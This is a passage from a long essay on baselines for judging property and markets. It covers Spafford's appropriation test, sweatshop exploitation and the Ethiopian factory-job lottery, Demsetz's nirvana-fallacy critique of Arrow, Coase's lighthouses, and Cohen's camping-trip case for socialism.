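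To choose between such rules, we have to compare their results. Kogelmann (2018) does this with a formal model in *Enough and as Good*. Left-libertarians interpret Locke's condition as entitling everyone to an equal share of unowned resources, while right-libertarians place few or no limits on what people may take. On assumptions Kogelmann considers plausible, the right-libertarian rule serves the values behind left-libertarianism better than the left-libertarian rule does. This is the kind of answer Cohen's objection requires, because it compares one way of owning things with another. How far it helps B depends on whether the assumptions hold.

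### A world without the appropriator

Jesse Spafford, who defends a form of anarchism, thinks libertarians should keep the proviso and give up almost all private property. In *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, Spafford (2023) proposes that an appropriation must leave nobody worse off than they would be in the nearest possible world where the appropriator did not exist. In comparing the two worlds, he assumes that everyone respects whatever rights people have in each.

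Spafford's argument against Nozick's baseline begins with a surgical example. While surgeons save a patient's life, a nurse puts a small metal sphere in the patient's chest. The patient is much better off than if there had been no operation, but this doesn't justify inserting the sphere. We should compare her condition with what it would have been after the same operation without the sphere. Similarly, suppose a farmer takes a field to grow peanuts, and a neighbour who used to enjoy walking there is allergic to them. The neighbour gains a great deal from other people's farms, so she may be better off than in a world without property. Spafford denies that those gains can justify this farmer's taking the field, which has only made her worse off.

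Someone who agrees with Schmidtz could reply that the farmer is only making a permitted move in a beneficial game. Spafford answers that a good whole justifies only the parts that help make it good. The surgeon's incision helps to save the patient, and the sphere does not. But a rule can do good that we cannot find by looking at each case separately. If every neighbour could challenge a farmer's title by showing that the field did nothing for them, fewer people might plant anything.

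Spafford also considers a baseline where the appropriator exists but does nothing, which is close to the baseline in Immerman's "worse than nothing" account. He imagines that people carry a man into a doorway against his will. A fire breaks out inside, the man stays where he is, and someone who cannot get past him is badly hurt. On this baseline, the man would not count as harming that person, because he did nothing. But if he had not existed, the way out would have been open. Spafford prefers the baseline where the man does not exist, though he adjusts it so that people's past benefits to others do not excuse their later harms.

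The new baseline does not by itself rule out much property, since an owner may improve a thing or protect it from overuse. But Spafford adds a second condition. An owner can waive some rights and enforce others, and no possible choice of which to waive may leave anyone worse off than if the owner had not existed. Suppose an explorer claims a waterfall where a hiker wants to swim every morning. The hiker does not know that her sunscreen would permanently spoil the only drinking water, so she gains if the explorer always keeps her out. But the explorer could let her in once and never again. She would then have spoiled water for life and only one swim, whereas without the explorer she would have had the same water and a swim every morning. Because the explorer *could* do this, the claim fails.

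Almost everything people might own fails in a similar way. If A had never existed, B would have farmed the field alone and grown at least 8 bushels. The wage of 9 may be an improvement, but A could have let B onto the field only to walk across it, and B would have starved. So A's taking fails, though not for Cohen's reason. B could have had 14 bushels only by employing A, and A does not exist in the world Spafford uses for comparison. Spafford's baseline is stricter than Nozick's in practice, but it omits the alternative central to Cohen's objection.

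The same test lets people own their bodies, at least against certain uses. If I refuse to give you my kidney, you are no worse off than if I had never existed, because there would have been no kidney to take. Land would exist without its owner, so keeping you off it can leave you worse off. Reason's *A Social Anarchist Issues a Challenge* notes that Spafford makes no exception for personal belongings, not even the toothbrush that many anarchists would let people keep.

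The test is so strict partly because one person's loss is enough to defeat a claim. Spafford describes a fishpond that people will empty within weeks unless somebody owns it. Most of them would gain from an owner who sold them fish for years, but if just one person wants fish only in the short term, nobody can own the pond. That person then has something very like the veto that made joint ownership unattractive. Spafford thinks a principle of equality still governs how people use unowned things, so that they end up worse off than others only through their own choices. We can't tell from his baseline whether people could protect a pond or a reef as well under that principle as by owning it, because that depends on how the two arrangements would work.

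## Factory jobs in Ethiopia: better than nothing, or worse than what was possible?

In Cohen's example of the field, B works for A because A has left B nothing better to do. Defenders of low-paid factories in poor countries often accept that the workers have few good options, but argue that the factory job is the best one available and so does them some good. Critics call such factories *sweatshops*, workplaces with low pay, long hours and harsh or dangerous conditions, and say that they exploit people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting people as taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen even when both sides gain. The two camps can therefore agree that a worker is better off than she would be with no job, and still disagree about whether the firm wrongs her.

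### The non-worseness claim

*Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (Zwolinski 2007) starts from the worker's choice. Her taking the job is strong evidence that she prefers it to her alternatives, so removing it, for instance through a ban or a boycott, will probably harm her. This gives outsiders a reason not to interfere, but it does not show that the firm treats her as it should. To show that as well, the firm's defenders can add the *non-worseness claim*, which Wertheimer named but did not accept. The full argument has five steps.

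1. The worker takes the factory job because it is better for her than her other options.
2. She consents to it, and it has no bad effects on anyone else.
3. The firm would do her no wrong if it hired nobody.
4. If a deal is better for someone than no deal, she consents to it and it has no bad effects on others, then making the deal cannot be morally worse than making no deal. This is the non-worseness claim.
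5. So the firm does her no serious wrong by hiring her on poor terms.

The baseline in step 4 is no deal at all, much as in Nozick's test for productive exchange. According to *Exploitation, Social Justice*, the claim is supposed to hold even if the terms are unfair by some other standard. Defenders therefore don't have to deny that the factory exploits people. In *Exploitation as a Path to Development*, Barnes (2013) describes them as replying that, if this is exploitation, both sides gain from it and agree to it.

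Zwolinski supports the argument by comparing firms. An American company that makes everything at home does nothing for poor workers abroad, yet hardly anyone blames it. In 1996 Nike's plant in Serang, Indonesia, paid 5,200 rupiah a day, while a typical farm worker earned 2,000. Critics blamed Nike for doing too little for its factory workers, but they didn't blame it for doing nothing for the farm workers, who were poorer. It seems odd to blame a firm more for helping a little than for not helping at all.

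### Which step the critics reject

Some critics reject step 3. In a shipping case that Wertheimer discusses, a tug's crew offered a rope to a vessel in distress for £1,000. The vessel's master agreed, but later sued and got £800 back. The vessel was much better off than if the tug had left. But Wertheimer thought the crew had no right to leave, so the right baseline was a rescue at a reasonable price. The same reasoning applies to Nozick's drowning swimmer if the man in the boat has a duty to help. The shipping case does not refute step 4, which is compatible with the crew doing wrong by leaving.

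To use the same reply against a factory, a critic would have to show that the firm may not simply stay away. As an article in the magazine Noema explains, three claims cannot all be true: that the firm wrongs the workers it hires on poor terms, that it may permissibly hire none of them, and that the non-worseness claim is correct. People who are sure of the first and third must conclude that hiring nobody is wrong too, even for an American company that stays at home. *Exploitation, Social Justice* also suggests that neglect may be worse than we thought.

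Other critics reject step 4. *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim* (2022) argues that factory owners must pay a non-exploitative wage even though they have a right not to hire anyone. People acquire some other duties only by getting involved. Bob had no duty to adopt the dog he neglects, but now that he has, he must feed it, even if it would have starved without him. A defender of step 4 can answer that the worker, unlike the dog, agreed to the arrangement. The question is then how much her agreement can excuse when she had so few options.

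The philosopher Ruth Sample holds that exploiting people degrades them in a way that neglecting them does not, even if neglect leaves them worse off. Zwolinski replies that it is unclear how paying a worker a wage she freely accepts can treat her as a mere means. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* goes further, arguing that consent is valid in many standard cases of exploitation, and that if valid consent makes a deal permissible, many of these cases are not wrong. Preiss (2015), in *Global Labor Justice and the Limits of Economic Analysis*, challenges the non-worseness claim, arguing that people judge sweatshops by several values, and asks how relevant economic analysis is to each.

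One can also reject step 4 and still oppose a ban. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* defends the view that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing in order to do more good. On this view, a firm may wrong its workers by paying them so little, but closing the factory would be a mistake if it left them poorer.

Steps 1 and 2 can fail because of what a firm does outside the factory. Zwolinski accepts that his argument fails as it stands if sweatshops persuade a government to make unions harder to form throughout the country. The sweatshops would then have helped to make workers' alternatives worse, like the employer in Zimmerman's example who prevents anyone from building a boat. But he thinks that for most workers this has already happened, and that what matters is the options they have now. This is a good reason not to take their jobs away, but a weaker reason to excuse the firm,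 which could otherwise improve its moral position by first making people desperate.

Step 1 also makes the factual claim that the job is better than the alternatives. Zwolinski cites research that found sweatshop wages were three to seven times the national income in the Dominican Republic, Haiti, Honduras and Nicaragua. But people who get factory jobs may differ from those who don't, so comparing their incomes can be misleading. An experiment can avoid this problem by offering jobs by lottery.

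### A lottery for factory jobs

Blattman and Dercon (2016), in *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies*, report such an experiment in Ethiopia. They approached more than 300 firms. Most were willing to take part, but only five planned to hire a large batch of workers at once: a water-bottling plant, a vegetable farm, a flower farm, a shoe factory, and a textile and garment factory. At these firms, 947 people applied for jobs and passed the usual screening between 2010 and 2013. Four in five were women, and their average age was 22. Most had done no work in the previous month.

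The lottery gave 304 applicants a job offer and 285 a grant of about $300 with five days of business training. The other 358, the control group, received neither. The jobs paid $1 to $1.50 a day, and the work week was 45 to 50 hours. The workplaces were professional and well maintained, and the firms never coerced anyone. But workers faced dust, chemical fumes and long periods of standing, and some reported fainting.

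One in ten people offered a job did not turn up on the first day. Almost a third had quit within a month, counting those who never came, and 77 percent had quit within a year. Most left factory work altogether, and many told interviewers that they had quit without another job to go to. After a year, 32 percent of the job group worked in a factory or on a commercial farm, compared with 20 percent of the control group and 9 percent of the grant group.

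The job offer had no clear effect on earnings after a year. The control group was earning 34 birr a week, in 2010 prices, and the group offered jobs was earning about 3 birr more, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 birr to a gain of about 12. Factory work offered more regular hours, but it seemed to pay almost a quarter less per hour than other work. The grant raised earnings by about 12 birr a week, or roughly a third.

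The job offer also seems to have damaged people's health. In the job group, 7.3 percent had serious difficulty with at least two everyday tasks, such as carrying water or walking two kilometres, compared with 4 percent in the control group. Only a few people reported such problems, all the health data were self-reported, and the difference in health between the job and grant groups was not statistically significant. But the result is consistent with workers' accounts of dust, chemicals and repetitive strain. There was also weak evidence that people offered a job were slightly more satisfied with their lives.

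*The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health* (2018), the published version of the study, explains that people took these jobs largely to cope with setbacks, using the factory as a stopgap while they looked for something better. This partly supports step 1, because a stopgap can be valuable to someone with no income, and the surveys after a year could not measure what people earned in their first weeks. However, Blattman and Dercon found no sign that the job offer raised total income over the year. And if taking a job is evidence that it is better than the alternatives, quitting it with nothing else lined up is evidence that it no longer is. Many applicants knew little about the work beforehand, and often learned the salary only when the firm hired them.

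### Five years later

*Impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial jobs on youth* (Blattman, Dercon and Franklin, 2020) traced 84 percent of the applicants about five years after the lottery. By then the three groups were nearly indistinguishable. The job group earned about 4 birr a week less than the control group and the grant group about 2 birr less, but neither difference was statistically significant. Few people still worked in factories, and those who had been offered a factory job were no longer clearly more likely to work in one.

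The health problems seem to have gone too. Serious difficulties had become less common overall, which suggests that the earlier problems were mostly temporary, not that the control group had developed them too by doing harmful factory work later. The benefits of the grant also faded, as many recipients gave up their businesses while people in the control group started their own. Blattman and colleagues estimate that the grant's total effect on earnings over five years was worth far less than the grant.

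Other experiments in Ethiopia found more favourable results for factory jobs, at least at first. *Short-Run Welfare Impacts of Factory Jobs* reports on 827 young women, some of whom received help with applying and starting work at three factories. Their monthly income rose by nearly 30 percent, but their health got worse and their opinion of factory work fell. Four years later, the effects on employment and income had largely disappeared. In *Jobs and political participation* (2021), by contrast, women randomly assigned job offers still had higher earnings and more formal employment after about three years. Since the experiments involved different firms and applicants, the results from five firms cannot settle whether factory jobs in general leave people better off.

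### One result and four baselines

The table compares the job group's earnings after a year, about 37 birr a week, with four baselines.

| Baseline | Weekly earnings in the baseline | Effect of the job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Historical: before the lottery | 10 birr | gain of 27 |
| Counterfactual: no offer | 34 birr | gain of 3, possibly due to chance |
| Counterfactual: the grant and training | 46 birr | loss of 9 |
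| The same job on better terms | not measured | loss, if the firm could have paid more |

Workers' earnings rose by 27 birr, but nearly all of this gain would have happened without the factory, because most of the control group found work too. People tend to apply for factory jobs when they are out of work, so their incomes are likely to rise afterwards whether or not they get the job. Comparing workers' earnings before and after would therefore overstate the factory's effect.

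The non-worseness claim uses the second row. If we count only earnings, the job group did no worse than the control group, so the claim holds. If we also count the health problems, the average applicant may have been slightly worse off after a year, so step 1 would fail for many of the people the argument is supposed to cover. By the five-year survey, the job offer had made little difference either way.

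The grant looks like a better option, but Blattman and Dercon warn that it is not a realistic alternative to the job, because nobody outside the experiment was going to offer it. A shoe factory that hires someone for a dollar a day has not deprived her of $300. The third row is more relevant to a government or charity deciding whether to attract factories or give people money, though the grant's advantage did not last.

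Critics who accuse the firm of exploitation need the fourth row, for which the experiment provides no figure. Nobody randomly offered some applicants the same job with higher pay, more breaks or better safety equipment. Critics also need a standard for what the better terms should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several, which would give different answers here:

- On a *basic needs* standard, the firm should pay enough for its workers to meet their basic needs. A dollar a day might well fall short.
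- On Wertheimer's *fair market value* standard, a fair wage is what a competitive market would pay if nobody were under undue pressure or short of information. These workers moved easily between jobs, and Blattman and Dercon write that, apart from the health effects, this looked like a fairly competitive labour market. The wage might therefore be close to fair, though applicants knew very little about the work.
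- On Hillel Steiner's *historical* standard, a low wage is exploitative only if an earlier injustice made it possible. To apply it, we would need to know why these applicants had so few options.

The experiment also does not measure how people would fare in a country without such factories, because the control group lived in a country that had them. Over the year, 43 percent of the control group worked in a factory or on a commercial farm for at least a month, and the firms in the study hired 13 percent. If all the factories closed, more people would compete for casual work, and its pay might fall. In the long run, growing demand for factory workers may also raise wages and improve conditions throughout the economy. A comparison between individual applicants in the same towns leaves out both effects.

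### Would better terms mean fewer jobs?

Defenders of the factories often reply that higher wages would make firms hire fewer people, so many of the workers would never get the job in the better-terms baseline. This reply fails if firms could pay the higher wage and keep their staff. But if no firm could pay it and stay open, a critic who uses it as the baseline commits the nirvana fallacy.

The evidence on whether the five firms could have paid more is mixed. Ethiopia had no legal minimum wage, so the firms could set pay as they liked. Managers disliked losing so many workers, but replacements were easy to find and needed almost no training, so firms had little reason to pay more. When Blattman and Dercon asked managers why they did not raise wages, some thought it would reduce profits and others said they lacked the cash. Some firms failed to keep pay in line with inflation. Only the lack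 of cash suggests that firms could not have paid more. A firm that expects lower profits may still be able to afford a rise, and a firm that overlooks inflation cuts real pay without checking what it can afford.

Zwolinski suggests looking at profits, since unusually high profits would be some evidence that a firm could share more with its workers. The five Ethiopian firms had lower profits than a representative sample of industrial firms in the capital, which supports the defenders. But most of the five produced for export, and this comparison leaves out the profits of foreign companies that buy and resell their goods.

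The case against raising pay also depends on how much people lose if they miss out on one of these jobs. Suppose a factory with 100 workers raises pay by a fifth and, as a result, employs only 90. The experiment suggests that if the other ten fare like the control group, on average they will earn about as much after a year as they would have if offered a job, and may be healthier. The 90 who stay are better paid. The loss of ten jobs is then a much weaker objection to the pay rise than it would be if the alternative were destitution.

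However, an average can hide large losses for a few people. Among applicants whose background suggested poor prospects elsewhere, the offer raised weekly earnings by about 11 birr, nearly doubling them, though this estimate is uncertain. If these are the people who miss out on jobs because of the pay rise, they could lose a great deal. A national minimum wage might also remove many more jobs than one firm's decision, making other work harder to find.

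## Paying for invention: Demsetz against Arrow and the origin of the nirvana fallacy

Critics who say that a factory should have paid more need some evidence that it could have. Harold Demsetz made a similar demand in 1969, in reply to the American economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a free market spends too little on invention. The two disagreed about what to compare the market with.

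### Why a market might invest too little

Economists had shown that, under certain assumptions, a perfectly competitive market reaches a *Pareto optimum*, a state in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. Arrow argued that these assumptions fail for invention. Inventors cannot pass on all their risk or keep others from copying their discoveries, and any price they charge for a discovery discourages people from using it.

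To explain the problem of risk, Arrow imagined an ideal economy with markets in "commodity-options", contracts to deliver a good only if a certain event occurs. A farmer could sell one quantity of wheat for delivery if the rain is good and another if it is bad. She would know her income before planting, so she could choose the most productive crop without worrying about the weather. Real economies have only partial substitutes, such as insurance and company shares. Insurance also makes people less careful, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. Someone with fire insurance has less reason to prevent fires, and an inventor insured against failure would have less reason to work for success. A large company can spread its risk over many small projects, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

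Information is also hard to sell. Buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have it, and by then they have got it for free. They can also pass it on at little cost. Patents only partly help. If someone discovers that a metal resists heat, another inventor may decide to test similar metals, and Arrow thought no workable patent law could make the second inventor pay for the hint. He expected the market to neglect basic research most, because its results are useful mainly to other researchers.

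Even a perfect patent would discourage some people from using a discovery, though their use would leave no less of it for others. Ideally everyone could use it for free, but then nobody could recover the cost of research by selling it. Nozick worried that patents might deprive independent inventors of something, whereas Arrow counted every use that the price discourages as a loss.

### Five inventions

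Arrow analysed the effect of the price with a model of an invention that lowers production costs. Suppose competing firms make lamps for 60 each, and the number people buy is 100 minus the price. The firms sell 40 lamps at 60 each. An invention then cuts the cost to 40. If every firm could use it for free, the price would fall to 40 and people would buy 60 lamps. Society would save 20 on each of the original 40 lamps, or 800 in total. Buyers would value the extra 20 lamps at 50 each on average, 10 more than they cost to make, which adds 200, so the invention is worth 1,000.

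The inventor can collect only 800 of this. Firms will pay a royalty of at most 20 per lamp, because they can go back to the old method. At that royalty the price stays at 60, and nobody buys the extra 20 lamps.

Now suppose five industries like this one each need their own invention, and the research would cost 300, 450, 600, 750 and 900. The table shows how much research goes ahead as we add Arrow's obstacles one at a time.

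| What the funder considers | Return per invention | Inventions made | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole benefit to society (the ideal) | 1,000 | 5 | 3,000 |
| Royalties only | 800 | 4 | 2,100 |
| Royalties, which must exceed the cost by a quarter because of the risk | 800 | 3 | 1,350 |
| The same, but copying halves the royalties | 400 | 1 | 300 |

The ideal is to spend 3,000, but this market spends 300. Arrow concluded that a free enterprise economy would "underinvest in invention and research (as compared with an ideal)". To reach the ideal, he wrote, the government or some other body that does not depend on profit would have to pay for research.

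Jack Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out an opposing force that the model of the lamps leaves out. People can profit from knowing something before others do. Someone about to reveal a cheap way of cleaning cotton, for example, can first buy land suitable for growing it. Part of this profit comes at the expense of whoever sold the land, so the hope of such profits could draw more money into research than the research is worth to society.

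### Three errors

Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, accepted that the market falls short of Arrow's ideal but denied that this makes it inefficient. He recommended replacing the "nirvana approach" with a "comparative institution approach", which compares arrangements that could really exist. An ideal can still serve as a standard if we measure every real alternative against it, not only the market. Demsetz thought the nirvana approach made people especially prone to three errors.

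The *grass is always greener* fallacy is to assume that an alternative works better without examining it. Demsetz found it in Arrow's conclusion that government or another non-profit body would have to finance research. He answered that we cannot tell whether this would be an improvement if we study only the free market. In *Alligators in Nirvana*, the American financial regulator Hester Peirce illustrates the fallacy with an example from the economist George Stigler, in which the judge of a singing contest hears the first singer make mistakes and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

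Suppose a government agency pays for all five inventions and lets everyone use them for free. The inventions are worth 5,000 and cost 3,000, for a net gain of 2,000. The market makes only the cheapest one, for a net gain of between 500 and 700, depending on how far copying lowers the price of lamps. If the agency also spends 1,000 on research that leads nowhere, it still does better than the market. If it wastes 1,600, it does worse. We can't tell which is more likely from the size of the market's shortfall.

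Arrow discussed such problems in his last few pages, where he asked how a government would decide what to spend and how it would get value for money. He cited the economist C. J. Hitch's view that officials avoid risky research and centralise too much. In a comment printed after the paper, Hitch described how the American military bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the winner got a production contract. Later the Air Force chose between drawings and usually paid even for those, so companies had good reason to promise too much. But prototypes had become so expensive that Hitch saw no point in condemning this system without a practical alternative. According to the Fraser Institute, Demsetz acknowledged Arrow's discussion of government but complained that it had not led Arrow to reconsider his verdict on the market.

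The *free lunch* fallacy is to treat a remedy as if it cost nothing. Arrow wrote that when firms are unwilling or unable to bear risks and cannot pass them on, the result is a "non optimal allocation of resources". Demsetz replied that markets in commodity-options might be missing because they would cost more to run than they are worth. If a farmer values the peace of mind from a contract at 5, but the contract would cost 8 to draw up and enforce, its absence is no loss. Demsetz compared this to miners leaving some iron ore in the ground because it is too expensive to dig up, which nobody calls inefficient.

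The Fraser Institute suggests that Demsetz could have made a stronger case after the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973. But that exchange began with options on company shares. The value of those options depends on share prices, and they do not let an inventor insure a research project against failure, so they are weak evidence that the markets Arrow had in mind can exist.

The *people could be different* fallacy is judging an arrangement by how it would work if people had other motives. Demsetz found it in Arrow's remarks on moral hazard. Insurance could cover everything only if people with insurance were as careful as people without it. Demsetz thought moral hazard was a cost of insurance, just as shirking is a cost of employing people. He also thought that if people dislike risk, this preference should count when we judge efficiency. Officials dislike risk too, and Demsetz believed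 politicians held back from improving the postal service because they might lose votes if postal workers lost their jobs.

Demsetz gave a similar answer to the complaint that patents restrict the use of information. Making every invention free would get the most out of those we already have, but it would remove the royalties that pay for new ones. Arrow knew this, and wrote that an ideal socialist economy would separate the inventor's reward from what users pay. He added in a footnote that, according to two colleagues, the Soviet Union already did so. This was a real alternative of the kind Demsetz wanted economists to study, but Arrow did not discuss how well it worked.

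They also disagreed about whether competition or monopoly gives more reason to invent. If a single protected firm made all the lamps, it would sell 20 at a price of 80 before the invention and 30 at 70 afterwards. Its profit would rise from 400 to 900, a gain of 500, whereas an inventor who licensed the invention to competing firms would earn 800. Arrow concluded that monopoly weakens the incentive to invent. Demsetz objected that the monopoly gains less partly because it makes fewer lamps. If a competitive industry also sold 20 lamps before the invention, a royalty of 20 per lamp would earn the inventor only 400, less than the monopolist's 500. Arrow's figures are relevant to what would happen if the monopoly lost its protection, and Demsetz's to a comparison of industries of equal size.

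### What Demsetz's reply proves

Arrow argued that the market falls short of an ideal, and that reaching the ideal would require a funder that does not depend on profit. Demsetz shows that this does not imply that any actual government would do better. Arrow did not quite say it would, but readers could easily take him to mean it.

Demsetz's reply does not show that the market does better either. He wrote about the gaps in insurance that a better arrangement may well exist, but that Arrow "has not demonstrated it" (quoted in *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions*, 2015). Until someone has examined the alternatives, calling the market efficient is as premature as calling it inefficient. Demsetz was more confident about abolishing *legal* monopolies, because we know that governments can abolish them and roughly how competition works afterwards. *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* concludes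 that government policy is much less likely than abolishing legal monopolies to improve on the market, but Demsetz's argument supports only the weaker claim that the effects of government policy are harder to predict.

Some of Demsetz's admirers place the burden of proof on government. Peirce, for example, holds that regulators must justify any interference with people's freedom to make contracts. But she bases this on Anthony de Jasay's views about liberty, a moral premise that someone could reject without committing any of the three errors Demsetz identified.

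In other work, Demsetz described alternatives himself. Hazlett's *The Nirvana Fallacy in "Hipster Antitrust"* recounts Demsetz's argument about utilities, such as an electricity company that is the only supplier in a town. Economists usually proposed that the government regulate its prices. Demsetz pointed out that firms could instead bid for the right to supply the town by promising low prices, as they already did in some places. Whether bidding works better than regulation is an empirical question.

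For invention, much of that evidence was still missing fifty years later. In *The Economics of Inventive Activity over Fifty Years*, Arrow (2012) asked whether there was really no way to measure how much patents encourage invention. From talking to lawyers and businesspeople, he had the impression that patents matter only for a limited range of products, such as medicines. Yet even some medicines do not depend on them. The best treatments for the deadly form of malaria use drugs developed from sweet wormwood by Chinese scientists, who published their results anonymously and filed no patents.

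### If every obstacle counts as a cost

Demsetz's treatment of missing markets can be extended to justify almost anything. If people have not adopted a better arrangement, something must have stopped them, perhaps ignorance, mistrust or the difficulty of reaching agreement. If we count every such obstacle as a cost, then whatever exists is optimal, because any alternative would have cost too much. Carl Dahlman drew attention to this problem in *The Problem of Externality* (1979).

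The legal scholar Guido Calabresi reached a similar conclusion in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991). He argued that people will already have made any change that helps some and hurts nobody, unless it costs too much, so a society can improve only by learning something new or by making some of its members worse off. The Pareto test, which requires that a change hurt nobody, therefore gives reformers no guidance.

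Leeson, in *Logic is a Harsh Mistress*, describes institutions in just this way, as the result of people trading property rights until another trade would cost more than it is worth. The philosopher Mark Sagoff accepts that no market is ever inefficient in this sense, but adds that different institutions may still make one society more productive than another. The farmer's contract shows how both can be true. It was not worth making at a cost of 8, but it would be if a new law provided a standard form that cut the cost to 3. The market was efficient under the old law, even though the new law would be better. So before we accept that a missing market is no loss, we have to decide which costs to treat as fixed. That may be partly a moral question, as Heath argues feasibility is.

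Demsetz's followers do not always apply his reasoning evenly. The Fraser Institute calls the absence of many commodity-options a market success, because markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. But it treats the existence of American rice subsidies as evidence that government is inefficient. By the same reasoning, the subsidies might survive because removing them would cost too much. The Institute also accuses a textbook of the nirvana approach for explaining why nobody sells insurance against becoming poor. The quoted passage explains only why this market is missing and does not suggest that a government would do better.

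### Beavers and holdouts

Two years before he criticised Arrow, Demsetz published *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967), which describes how native hunters in Quebec established exclusive rights over beaver territory after French traders made furs more valuable. Before they had these rights, a hunter who spared an animal only left it for someone else, as on Schmidtz's coral reefs. The hunters could have agreed to limit hunting, but Demsetz argued that such agreements cost too much to reach, so private ownership was the better solution.

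In *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole calls this essay a perfect example of the nirvana approach. Demsetz examined the cost of agreeing to limit hunting but not the cost of agreeing to divide the land. He also assumed that the hunters started with no rules about access and that any new rule needed everyone's consent. A holdout who could block a limit on hunting could presumably also block a division of the land. Cole accepts that Demsetz's conclusion may be right but thinks the essay does not establish it.

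A defender of Demsetz could answer that the hunters need to divide the forest only once, but would have to keep renegotiating and enforcing limits on a shared one. But owners also have to guard their boundaries, and we cannot say which arrangement costs less without estimating both. Calling this the nirvana approach is also slightly unfair, because private and common property are both real arrangements. Demsetz's mistake was closer to the free lunch fallacy, since he left out some of the costs of the solution he favoured. Michelman, in *Ethics, Economics, and the Law of Property*, doubts that better estimates would be enough. He argues that economic reasoning from verified facts cannot establish even a presumption in favour of private property, and that defenders of private property must eventually appeal to moral premises.

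Comparing real institutions can also weaken the case for stronger property rights. Cole gives the example of Richard Epstein, who wanted courts to treat many more regulations as takings of property for which the government owes compensation. Neil Komesar replied that the courts could handle only a small fraction of the resulting claims, and that expanding the courts enough to handle the rest would change their character. Even property owners might be better off tolerating flawed legislatures. Komesar was following the economist Ronald Coase, who wrote in 1964 that we are "choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures".

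### Williamson's test of remediableness

The economist Oliver Williamson proposed a *remediableness* criterion, under which we presume that an existing arrangement is efficient unless a critic can describe a better feasible one that people could put into effect with an expected net gain. For example, a new keyboard layout might let people type faster, but we would still presume the current one is efficient if retraining everyone would cost more than the extra speed is worth.

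When critics apply the test to the five inventions, they must include the cost of setting up the agency. If the agency wastes 1,000, its net gain before that cost is 1,000, compared with at most 700 for the market. The critics are right if the agency costs 100 to set up, but wrong if it costs 600.

But suppose most of the 600 is the cost of overcoming a campaign by patent holders who want to stop the agency. Williamson thought reformers should take political obstacles into account, which is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to attempt a reform now. But if we judge the present arrangement this way, people can make it pass the test by resisting change. A slave society would pass if the owners fought abolition hard enough. Past cruelty helped Nozick's slave owner in a similar way. An arrangement can therefore be irremediable in Williamson's sense and still harm people.

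### Who paid for the lighthouses?

People can idealise markets as well as governments. Economists from John Stuart Mill to Paul Samuelson used the lighthouse as an example of something governments should provide. Ships can use the light without paying, and it costs nothing to let one more ship see it. An invention is similar in both respects.

In *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974), Coase looked at how Britain had paid for its lighthouses. England and Wales had 46 in 1820, and private individuals had built 34 of them. The owners' agents collected tolls from ships in port. An act of 1836 put all the lighthouses under Trinity House, an old corporation of seamen that already ran many of them, and by 1842 it had bought out the remaining private owners. Coase concluded that economists should stop using the lighthouse as an example of a service that only government could provide.

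Later scholars have disputed the common reading that this shows a free market can supply lighthouses. David Van Zandt argued in 1993 that the private owners depended heavily on the state. The Crown gave each owner an exclusive right to run a light. It also set the toll and made passing ships pay it, often with the help of customs officers. Shipowners had to pay even if they did not want the light, so the toll was much like a tax. Elodie Bertrand added in 2006 that the system was also inefficient, since the tolls were high and the lights often poor. Private owners could make a great deal of money, and Trinity House had to pay about £445,000 for a single lighthouse on the Skerries, off the coast of Wales.

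Coase had reported the Crown's role himself, but described it as only establishing and enforcing property rights. His critics think this understates what the state did. The history he uncovered is good evidence that private owners can run lighthouses when a government fixes the price and compels payment, but it is not evidence of whether they could do so without that help.

Rosolino Candela and Vincent Geloso offered some evidence of that kind in *The Lightship in Economics* (2018). In the 1730s a private lightship (a moored vessel carrying a light) operated at the Nore in the Thames estuary. They argue that it made a profit without government help in collecting payments, and that Trinity House then crowded out private lightships. But the Nore lies on the approach to London, where many ships passed and their owners were relatively easy to find. Voluntary payments might not have covered the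 upkeep of a light on a remote rock.

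## The camping trip and the dismissed dress cutter: judging capitalism against a socialism that does not exist

Historians could compare private lighthouses with public ones because both existed, but many critics of capitalism compare it with a socialism that nobody has built. Gilabert (2023), in *Comparing Socialism and Capitalism*, defines socialism as a system in which society democratically controls most of the means of production, such as land and factories. Under capitalism, private owners control most of them. Demsetz wanted economists to compare only real arrangements, which would exclude this kind of socialism. But people who argued for women's suffrage before any country had adopted it also had only a proposal to point to.

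### The camping trip

*Why Not Socialism?* (Cohen, 2009) begins with some friends on a camping trip. During the trip, the whole group controls the pots, fishing rods and canoes, whoever owns them at home. One person fishes, another cooks, and someone who hates cooking washes up. They could instead run the trip as a market, where one camper pays to use a knife, peels some potatoes and sells them to another. Cohen thinks most people would hate this, mainly because it would spoil the fellowship, but also because of the time spent bargaining.

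He then imagines some difficult campers. Harry is very good at fishing and wants the best fish for himself. Sylvia finds an apple tree and will share the apples only if the others give her less work or more room in the tent. Leslie, who was born with many knacks, wants to charge for explaining how to crack some nuts. The other campers think these demands are greedy. Nozick would be more sympathetic, at least to Sylvia. If nobody else would have found the tree, she has not worsened anyone's situation by claiming it.

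Cohen draws two principles from the trip. The first, *socialist equality of opportunity*, requires society to correct for every disadvantage that people did not choose, including a lack of talent. It allows differences that come from choice. If everyone earns the same hourly wage, people who work longer hours take home more, and those who prefer leisure have no complaint. It also allows inequality from fair gambles. If two people with $100 each bet $50 on a coin toss, one ends up with $150 and the other with $50.

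The other principle is *community*, which requires people to care about one another and limits some of the inequalities that equality of opportunity allows. Cohen imagines a rich man who has to take the bus for a day because his wife needs the car. He can grumble about this to another driver, but not to someone who is poor and rides the bus every day. Even if their incomes differ only because of choices and fair gambles, they no longer share a common life. Community also affects why people work. Campers help each other because somebody needs it, and they expect the same in return. In a market, people help others to get paid, and Cohen thinks they typically act from a mixture of greed and fear.

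### Could an economy run like this?

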